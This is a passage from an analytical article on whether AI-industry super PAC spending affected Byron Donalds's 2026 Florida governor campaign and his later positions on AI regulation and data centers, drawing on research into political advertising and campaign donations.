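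*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) used this kind of geographic comparison in part of its analysis of races from president down to state treasurer between 2000 and 2018. It compared neighboring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different amounts of advertising. It found that advertising moved votes, mainly by changing people's minds and not by getting more supporters to turn out. The effects were much larger in state and congressional races than in presidential ones, probably because voters know less about the candidates.

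Even a larger effect can still be small. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) used a similar design for presidential elections. It found that the gap between the parties' vote shares moved by about half a percentage point when one party's advertising advantage grew by one standard deviation, a sizable change given how much that advantage usually varies across counties.

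Kalla and Broockman (2018) were more skeptical in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They combined 49 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted a random subset of voters, and estimated that the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls or visits, so they are weaker evidence about television ads. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people early, but the effect faded before the election. Persuasion appeared more likely to work in primaries, where voters can't choose by party.

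The closest match to Florida is an experiment in Texas Governor Rick Perry's 2006 reelection campaign, described in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw, 2011). The campaign let the researchers randomly assign when and how heavily about $2 million of early advertising ran in different markets, while they interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. A heavy week of television ads raised Perry's support by roughly five points, but almost all of the gain disappeared within a week or two.

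Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found smaller effects in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*. In 59 experiments, mostly during the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed people either political ads or an unrelated commercial and then asked how they would vote. The political ads moved vote choice by about 0.7 points on average, even though the researchers asked almost immediately afterward.

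### A rough estimate for Florida

These findings allow a rough estimate of how many votes Donalds gained from about $2 million of advertising. The estimate requires assumptions about how many voters saw the advertisements, how many of those voters changed their minds, and how much of the effect lasted until they voted. The table also assumes that every vote Donalds gained came from his main opponent, so each one widens his margin by two votes.

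| Case | Voters reached | Persuaded at first | Effect that lasted | Votes gained | Share of actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, very generous | 100% | 5% | 100% | 85,000 | 44% |
| Primary, more realistic | 50% | 0.7% | 25% | 1,500 | 1% |
| General election, no fading | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 58,000 | 110% |
| General election, more realistic | 50% | 0.7% | 10% | 2,900 | 5% |

The very generous primary case applies the peak effect from Texas to every primary voter, with no fading over time. Even then, Donalds would have won comfortably without the ads. The effect in the realistic case might be too low, since an ad telling Republicans that Trump had endorsed Donalds could be unusually persuasive to those who didn't know. But tripling that effect would account for only about 2 percent of his margin.

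The general election is less clear-cut because the margin was so small. Jolly would have won if fewer than 53,000 people, or about 0.6 percent of those who voted, had switched to him from Donalds. Advertising with a typical effect could have been decisive only if nearly every voter had seen it and almost none of the effect had faded in the seven months between early April and November, which contradicts the Texas experiment. Even three times the effect in the realistic case would account for only about one-sixth of the margin.

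The percentages for reach and fading are guesses, and the estimate covers only publicly known advertising. Money spent in late October would have helped Donalds more than money spent in March. Leading the Future could have afforded the later spending, since it finished the election with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

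### How data centers became a campaign issue

Half of the Floridians surveyed in UNF's March poll named affordability or the cost of living as the state's most important problem. Political division came second with 12 percent, and immigration third with 8 percent. Data centers were not among the leading answers, but they soon became part of the argument about affordability because they use so much electricity and residents feared having to pay for it.

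Donalds's Republican rivals pressed the issue through the summer, and it remained an issue after the primary. In mid-September, *David Jolly, Byron Donalds turn AI data centers into Florida campaign battleground* (Saunders, 2026) described both nominees as using AI as campaign ammunition. Cameron and Commander later wrote that the candidates were fighting over affordability through the subjects of data centers, property insurance, taxes and Trump's agenda.

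Jolly's main proposal was a one-year moratorium on new data center construction. Donalds wanted development to continue under certain conditions. Jolly's proposal was easier to explain, and it let him appeal to people worried about their bills, water or land.

A moratorium would not have been easy to enact, because Jolly would probably have needed help from a legislature that had large Republican majorities and had just passed a milder data center law. The proposal also had little to do with Leading the Future's main goal of a light-touch federal standard for AI companies, since a state could stop building data centers for a year without regulating AI products such as chatbots.

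Yet voters had no reason to treat data centers and AI regulation as separate issues. The same industry wanted both the data centers and lighter rules, and voters could associate a donor with both. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that tracks money in politics, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout."

### Was the industry's support also a cost?

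The AI money gave Donalds's opponents a way to explain his support for data center construction, and Renner and Jolly both linked the two during the campaign. Without the money, opponents could still have criticized his position, but they would have had a harder time suggesting that someone had paid for it.

The timing also worked against Donalds. Most of the known help from Leading the Future came in the spring, when he was far ahead in a primary he was likely to win anyway. The attacks peaked between June and the fall, closer to when people voted. If the effects of political messages fade quickly, the benefit had mostly disappeared by November, when the criticism was still recent.

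The advertisements promoted Trump's endorsement, which was an advantage among Republicans but may have hurt Donalds in the general election. Jolly called him "Donald Trump's guy," and Cameron and Commander considered Donalds's closeness to the president one of his hardest problems. In September, reporters noticed that Donalds had removed pictures of Trump from his campaign website, but he still campaigned with Trump in late October.

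Donalds did worse than the rest of the Republican ticket, which fits the idea that the AI issue hurt him. Uthmeier, who had sued OpenAI in June, won about 46,000 more votes than Donalds. But Ingoglia and Simpson also won more votes than Donalds, and neither is known for opposing AI companies. Jolly, a former Republican, may have appealed to voters who otherwise chose Republicans, and a governor's race draws more attention than a race for chief financial officer. Donalds's margin was 0.6 to 1.6 points smaller than the others', and that gap reflects all of these differences combined.

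There is no direct measurement of whether the AI money lost Donalds votes. No published poll of this race appears to have asked voters whether they knew about the money and whether it changed their choice. Most people had probably never heard of Leading the Future. They were more likely to know that Donalds supported data centers, a position he might have taken without the group's support.

The money probably did not decide either election, and its net effect in November could have been slightly positive or slightly negative. A negative effect is more plausible than for most campaign money because the public disliked the industry that provided it.

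### The national record of AI super PACs

AI groups did poorly in the closest federal races. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, tracks both AI and cryptocurrency groups. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the morning after the election, she counted 12 competitive congressional races with a declared winner. The side the groups supported lost nine, won two and had a mixed result in one. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

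Those totals reflect crypto spending more than AI spending. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on one race, trying to keep Sherrod Brown from winning a Senate seat in Ohio. Without that race, more of the money in White's count went to winners than to losers. The count leaves out governors' races, so it doesn't include Donalds's victory.

Stan, using White's data, reported that AI groups alone spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Among candidates in competitive general elections, they spent the most backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. White put the total at nearly $4.1 million, while Stan reported that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Collins's supporters had similarly mocked Donalds as "Data Center Donalds."

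Leading the Future had a similar result in North Carolina's 1st congressional district, where it spent $509,000 supporting Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary. She won the primary but lost in November. A group favoring stronger AI rules had spent $612,000 against her.

Voters also opposed data centers beyond these races, siding against them in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same day, according to Stan. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over the centers had helped Democrats, who won control of Congress. Donalds therefore won even though both his party and his position on data centers were liabilities, so his narrow margin looks less like a failure than a comparison with DeSantis's 19-point victory in 2022 would suggest.

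Leading the Future avoided most of the risk. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mainly on safe seats, Stan reported, citing Wired. Bores's primary defeat in June was a win for the group, but perhaps not for its policies, because the candidate who beat him had also campaigned on AI safety.

The groups' own assessments are not very informative. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but its side had losses too. Besides backing Bores, it had spent $960,000 helping an Alabama Republican who won his primary and then lost in November. A Colorado Republican it opposed did lose his seat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

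Crypto's main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

In the primary, when Leading the Future's known advertising ran, Donalds was as likely to win as most of Fairshake's 74 favorites. The group could still make a similar claim about Florida, since it backed him and he won.

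## What is Donalds's AI policy, and did the money change it?

Since February 2026, Donalds has said publicly that Florida should lead in regulating AI, although Leading the Future wants the federal government to set the rules. In private, he has reportedly endorsed the light federal standard that the group favors. He supports building data centers if they pay for their own power and water. No known evidence shows that the group's money changed any of these positions. He will not face the decisions that could test the group's influence until he becomes governor on January 5, 2027.

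The table lists Donalds's main statements and actions on AI. The last column is a judgment based on what Leading the Future and its rival, Public First Action, say they want.

| Date | What Donalds said or did | Issue | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Voted for a budget bill that included a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | Preemption | Leading the Future |
| February 2026 | Said Florida "needs to lead" on AI | Preemption | Public First Action |
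| February 2026 | Called for distance between data centers and homes, and for centers to make their own power | Data centers | Unclear |
| March 2026 | Signed a pledge on AI in schools | Child safety | Both |
| June 1, 2026 | Disagreed with Trump over state regulation | Preemption | Public First Action |
| July 20, 2026 | Announced a bill on data centers' power and water | Data centers | Unclear |
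| July 2026 | Opposed a statewide data center moratorium | Data centers | Leading the Future |
| Reported August 2026 | Had privately endorsed a light-touch federal standard | Preemption | Leading the Future |
| November 2026 | Promised that communities could refuse data centers | Data centers | Unclear |

### Before the pledge

Donalds's most important act on AI before the pledge was his House vote in May 2025 on the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that contained the ten-year ban on state and local AI laws. All 215 yes votes came from Republicans, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025). Five Republicans did not vote for it. The Washington Examiner's *House passes landmark ‘one big, beautiful bill’ to deliver Trump’s tax cuts* (2025) named two who voted no and one who voted "present," and The Daily Beast's *Trump’s ‘Big Beautiful Bill’ Survives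 GOP Civil War to Pass House* named two who missed the vote. Donalds was not one of the five, so he must have voted yes.

The vote is weak evidence of his views on AI, because the bill contained much of Trump's second-term agenda. The House Energy and Commerce Committee voted separately on removing the ban, but Donalds did not serve on that committee. The Senate then struck the ban 99 to 1 (The Markup, 2025). Donalds said in July that he had taken part in many of the conversations about the legislation (Office of Rep. Byron Donalds, *Donalds Joins The Story with Martha MacCallum*, 2025), but that does not show whether he wanted to keep the ban.

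The Daily Caller News Foundation reported in an undated story, apparently from December 2025, that Donalds had echoed Trump's aim of moving the country ahead in the AI race. It contrasted him with James Fishback, who wanted Florida to make its own decisions about AI. Leading the Future therefore had some public reasons to see Donalds as friendly before it offered to help him.

### Who should regulate AI

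Donalds began talking about state leadership within about two weeks of the pledge. In his February interview on Fox Business, he said he did not want California, New York or Illinois to lead on AI because "they make dumb decisions," Bakich reported. He was arguing partly about which states should lead, and an AI company worried about strict rules in California might be comfortable with Florida setting the example.

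"Florida should lead" can also mean attracting the industry. In April, WGCU (2026) quoted Donalds using the phrase in support of building more data centers in the state.

He was clearer on June 1, when a Politico reporter asked where he disagreed with Trump. Donalds called AI a "slight disagreement" and said that "the states do need to lead" on regulation, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy*. He gave a mostly practical reason, saying he understood what Trump wanted but doubted that Congress could deliver it. He noted that the Senate had not even passed the Save America Act, a Republican bill on voter identification and proof of citizenship.

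Politico (2026) called this a significant split with the president, and it was for a candidate who had rarely differed from Trump in public. The policy difference may be smaller than that suggests. Donalds thought Trump mainly objected to California's attempts to regulate AI, and he suggested that Florida work with Texas and Tennessee on guardrails that would still let the industry grow. He did not say what should happen to state laws if Congress passed a national one.

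The Washington Examiner's *Byron Donalds voices rare disagreement with Trump on AI policy* (2026) noted that AI had produced more Republican backlash against Trump than most issues, which made it a relatively safe subject for disagreement. The day before the August primary, Donalds was asked again for an issue on which he thought independently of Trump, and he again named AI, according to Grabien's *The One Issue Where I Think Independently of President Trump Is A.I*.

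His private statements complicate this record. He endorsed a light-touch federal standard in questionnaires, but Insurance Journal, which carried Bloomberg's reporting, did not say who sent them, when he answered them or how they worded the question. If Leading the Future sent one, his answer could help explain why the group chose him, but only if he gave it before February.

Donalds had also privately supported DeSantis's approach to protecting children, so he did not simply say one thing in public and the opposite in private. The two positions conflict unless the federal standard leaves room for state child-safety rules. Donalds may want that exception, but he does not appear to have said so.

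His wife, Erika Donalds, whom Insurance Journal described as a "conservative and pro-AI activist," has been more consistently favorable to AI companies. Her August remarks on Fox Business do not establish his views, and her complaint about Washington does not make clear what she thinks Florida should do.

### Child safety and personal likeness

On AI, Donalds has been most consistent about children. He said in February that protecting them was "the number one thing" Florida had to do about AI, and that parents should know what their children were doing with AI tools. In March he signed a "Safety in AI Education Pledge" from Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group. The pledge calls for openness about how schools use AI, protection of students' data, and a guarantee that AI will remain a classroom aid, according to Moms for Liberty's *Parental rights and public safety define Byron Donalds’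 bid for Florida governor*.

The pledge, which concerns schools, covers only part of what DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights would have done. The bill's strictest rules were for companion chatbots, wherever children used them. On June 1, Donalds said he supported policies that could protect minors and give parents more control, and that people should be able to protect their name, image and likeness. The bill covered all of these subjects.

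Yet he declined to say whether the legislature should have passed the bill. He promised to "look at that policy again next year" and bring "common sense" to it, Politico reported. The Miami Herald wrote that his position put him in line with DeSantis. That is fair on whether states may regulate AI, but it goes too far on the bill, because Donalds does not appear to have said whether he would keep its parental consent rule, family lawsuits or large fines.

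Those details matter most to the companies. Leading the Future and Public First Action both say they want to protect children, so Donalds can support child safety in general without choosing between them. He would have to choose if he backed a law with large penalties and Congress then tried to override it.

### Data centers

Donalds supported data centers throughout the campaign, with conditions. "I'm not anti-data center. I'm pro having a plan," he said at Florida Gulf Coast University in February, according to the Miami Herald. He wanted the centers to generate their own power, be built away from homes and ranches, and avoid damaging the state's water. But he asked whether Florida wanted to leave the business of storing its data to Virginia and California.

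By summer he was emphasizing the conditions. A June advertisement promised that Floridians would not pay for AI data centers, and on July 20 he announced a federal bill, the Protecting Ratepayers Act (H.R. 9777). According to WPTV, it would make very large AI data centers supply their own electricity and water instead of relying on public utilities. Florida's new data center law, SB 484, is milder because it lets such centers use the grid if they pay the cost of their service.

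Donalds told the Associated Press that data center builders were "more than willing" to pay, which suggests the bill is less of a break with his backers than it looks. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI had already signed a voluntary pledge, organized by the Trump administration, to keep these costs off household bills. Brown (2026) noted in *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water, electricity* that it was unclear whether anyone could enforce the pledge. A law would therefore still add something. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told Brown that companies usually seek the best deal they can get from public utilities. He thought they were willing to pay more because they feared public opposition.

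Donalds also proposed this as a national rule, seven weeks after saying states should lead on AI. The two positions are consistent if he regards electricity costs and AI products as separate problems. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

Two days after announcing it, Donalds claimed that Florida's own law "ensures that utility rates will not go up due to data centers." Putterman (2026) rated this Half True in the PolitiFact fact-check *Donalds says FL law will prevent electric bill hikes from data centers*. The law requires regulators to "reasonably ensure" that data centers needing at least 50 megawatts pay their full cost of service, but it does not cap rates, and households could still pay more if heavy demand raised fuel costs. It covers four private utilities, which serve about 75 percent of Floridians, but not municipal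 utilities or rural cooperatives.

Donalds opposed a statewide moratorium on data centers but supported efforts by cities and states to protect water supplies and electric bills, according to *Byron Donalds opposes a statewide moratorium on data centers* (Newborn, 2026). In an August interview with WJCT, a Jacksonville public radio station, he said candidates who proposed moratoriums or bans "haven't sat down and done their homework." He said Florida's grid had five gigawatts of spare capacity, enough for five one-gigawatt data centers, and ruled out a 10-gigawatt project because it would raise everyone's bills.

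In Jacksonville Today's *Q&A* (2026), the interviewer asked Donalds whether voters had changed his mind. "Not so much that it's changed," he replied, saying he'd had more time for research. The record mostly supports him, since in February he had asked for self-supplied power, protected water and distance from homes. But he did start talking about those conditions much more, and he turned one of them into a bill.

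Public opposition explains that change better than campaign money does. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had called his state "the epicenter of AI development," began trying to restrict data centers in rural areas and end their tax incentives. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed new rules in August after years of courting the industry. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that both were facing attacks from election opponents over data centers, as Donalds was.

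### The promise to local communities

After winning in November, Donalds wrote on X, "If a local community says no data center, then no data center." He also promised to protect water, electric bills and residential neighborhoods. SB 484 already preserves cities' and counties' authority over land use, so the promise adds little to their legal powers, but it does commit him politically to respecting their decisions.

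The promise also fits poorly with his 2025 vote. The Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that the proposed ban on state AI laws would also have blocked many local limits on data centers. The bill's definition of an AI system included any "hardware, tool, or utility" that used AI. The advocacy group criticized Republicans in several other states who voted for the bill and later campaigned on local control.

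That reading is open to dispute, because the ban did not mention data centers and exempted laws that treated AI and other technology alike. But the National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents state lawmakers, warned about the same problem in May 2025, before data centers dominated these campaigns. Donalds had voted for a bill that might have prevented the local decisions he now promises to respect. Leading the Future's money could not have influenced that vote, because the group did not exist until three months later.

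### A first test in Auburndale

A proposed data center in Auburndale, a city of about 22,000 people in Polk County, could soon test the promise. Pace Road DC Development wants to convert two warehouses on a 75-acre industrial site. The data center would need about 350 megawatts of electricity at first and perhaps 700 megawatts when complete, according to *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor* (Commander, 2026).

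Fishback, who had lost to Donalds in the primary, asked him in November to oppose the project and use his full authority as governor to stop it. In a letter quoted in The Center Square's *Fishback calls on Donalds to oppose Auburndale data center*, Fishback said that more than 500 residents had attended a workshop to object and that the center could use as much power as 500,000 homes. The power estimate is plausible, since Putterman's figures for a 50-megawatt facility imply that 700 megawatts could supply between 420,000 and 700,000 homes.

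It is unclear who speaks for Auburndale. Many residents oppose the data center, but in December 2023 the city approved industrial zoning that allows one. The city is considering a one-year moratorium on data centers, but this project would be exempt because of its existing zoning. Aubrey Jewett, the University of Central Florida political scientist, told Commander the owners might sue if officials tried to stop the project now. He also thought opponents might be able to block it through the remaining permits.

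The Auburndale data center seems to meet some of Donalds's other conditions but not all. The developer says it would use recycled cooling water, draw only 4,665 gallons a day and pay all its electricity costs. At full size it would use 14 percent of the spare power that Donalds says Florida has. But he told WJCT that nobody wants a data center next door and seemed to endorse keeping them at least a mile from residential neighborhoods. Fishback counted more than 100 homes and two schools within a mile of the Auburndale site.

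The governor cannot simply cancel a city permit, but he appoints the Public Service Commission, which regulates electric rates, and the boards of the water management districts, which issue water permits. Until January, Donalds can at least say what he thinks the city should do. His team had not answered Commander's questions by November 17, and no later statement on the project appears to be public.

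Craig Agranoff, who teaches politics at Florida Atlantic University, told Commander that Donalds would have to balance supporters in technology and development against local opposition. But a refusal to intervene would not prove that donors had influenced him, because he could reasonably say that the city had already decided in 2023, or that he wanted to avoid a lawsuit.

### The transition and the 2027 bill

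The most relevant person in the new administration may be Lieutenant Governor-elect Bryan Avila, who knows the subject from sponsoring SB 484 as a state senator. However, his transition committee covers public safety and emergencies.

Donalds announced the heads of his policy committees around December 1. Tyler Sirois leads the committee on space, technology and defense, and Brian Murphy leads its subcommittee on technology and modernization. John-Paul Saenz and Christopher Vincze lead a subcommittee on energy and broadband, according to the North Fort Myers Neighbor's *Transition team committee chairs named* (2026). No committee has AI in its name. The committees are to consult experts and interested groups, then recommend policies and people to hire. AI groups could try to influence them before Donalds makes any official decisions.

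Tarren Bragdon chairs policy for the whole transition. Ryan Smith, the strategist who spoke for Donalds on AI when the pledge became public, is its executive director. *Byron Donalds’ Florida Transition Team Picks Ahead of Governor Inauguration* (Commander, 2026) also includes a statement from Donalds about his agenda, which mentions affordability, young people, "common-sense governance" and economic opportunity, but not AI.

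Donalds's June promise to look at the AI Bill of Rights again appears to be his latest public statement on it. The legislature's regular session begins on March 2, 2027. If the House blocks the bill again under its new speaker, Sam Garrison, Donalds won't have to decide whether to sign it. He could still show his preference by campaigning for the bill, as DeSantis did, or by not pressing the House to pass it.

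### What research says about donations and access

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get better access to politicians in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). They worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill. These members had all donated to campaigns, but the organization randomly chose whether to describe them to each office as local campaign donors or only as local constituents.

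In the experiment, congressional offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 12.5 percent of the time when they knew the visitors were donors, and 2.4 percent of the time when they did not. Random assignment makes it likely that the word "donor" caused the difference. But only about a dozen offices offered such a meeting, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment did not measure whether meetings changed anyone's vote.

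Evidence that donations change votes is weaker. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 earlier studies in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In roughly three out of four cases, contributions had either no statistically significant effect on legislators' votes or the opposite of the expected effect. Much of the apparent link between money and votes arises because donors support politicians who already agree with them.

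*Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, compared how corporate donors fared when the candidates they supported, including candidates for governor, narrowly won or narrowly lost. On average, the companies did not appear to gain financially when their candidates won.

These studies concern direct contributions, which are usually much smaller than $2 million in advertising but which the candidate controls. Averages can also hide a few large favors. A donor might more easily influence a technical provision that few voters notice than a highly publicized vote, and an AI bill contains many such provisions.

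### Access, agreement and changed decisions

The research makes it plausible that Leading the Future's spending would help it get a meeting with Donalds or his senior staff. No record of such a meeting has become public, though Florida's broad public records law may make his official calendar available once he takes office.

Donalds denies that donors shape his policies. "I'm not bought and paid for by anybody," he told WJCT. He said he tells prospective donors about his vision without asking which policies they want. But he also answered questionnaires about AI, which interest groups can use to ask a candidate directly about policy. It would be useful to know whether Leading the Future sent one of them.

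There is better evidence that Donalds already agreed with the group. He said he had favored low taxes and light regulation since his first campaign for Congress in 2012. He voted for the bill containing the 2025 ban, and he had apparently praised Trump's AI ambitions before the pledge. None of this proves that he supported preemption, but a group looking for a business-friendly governor would not have needed to change his general outlook.

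There is no good evidence that the money changed Donalds's decisions. His public position on state regulation moved further from Leading the Future's after the pledge. Public First Action's advertising had not begun when he broke with Trump in June, so it did not cause the break. He could have anticipated the group's support, but nothing known suggests that he did.

This does not rule out a less visible effect. Without the industry's support, Donalds might have endorsed DeSantis's bill outright in June or accepted a moratorium. But he had other reasons to avoid both, including his relationship with Trump, the House's opposition to the AI bill and his general dislike of regulation, so it is impossible to know what he would have said without the money.

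The details of a 2027 AI bill would be better evidence than another statement about guardrails. Donalds could support parental controls, which are popular, while asking lawmakers to remove families' right to sue or narrow the rules on users' data. Drafts and correspondence might then show whether an industry group had asked for the same changes first.
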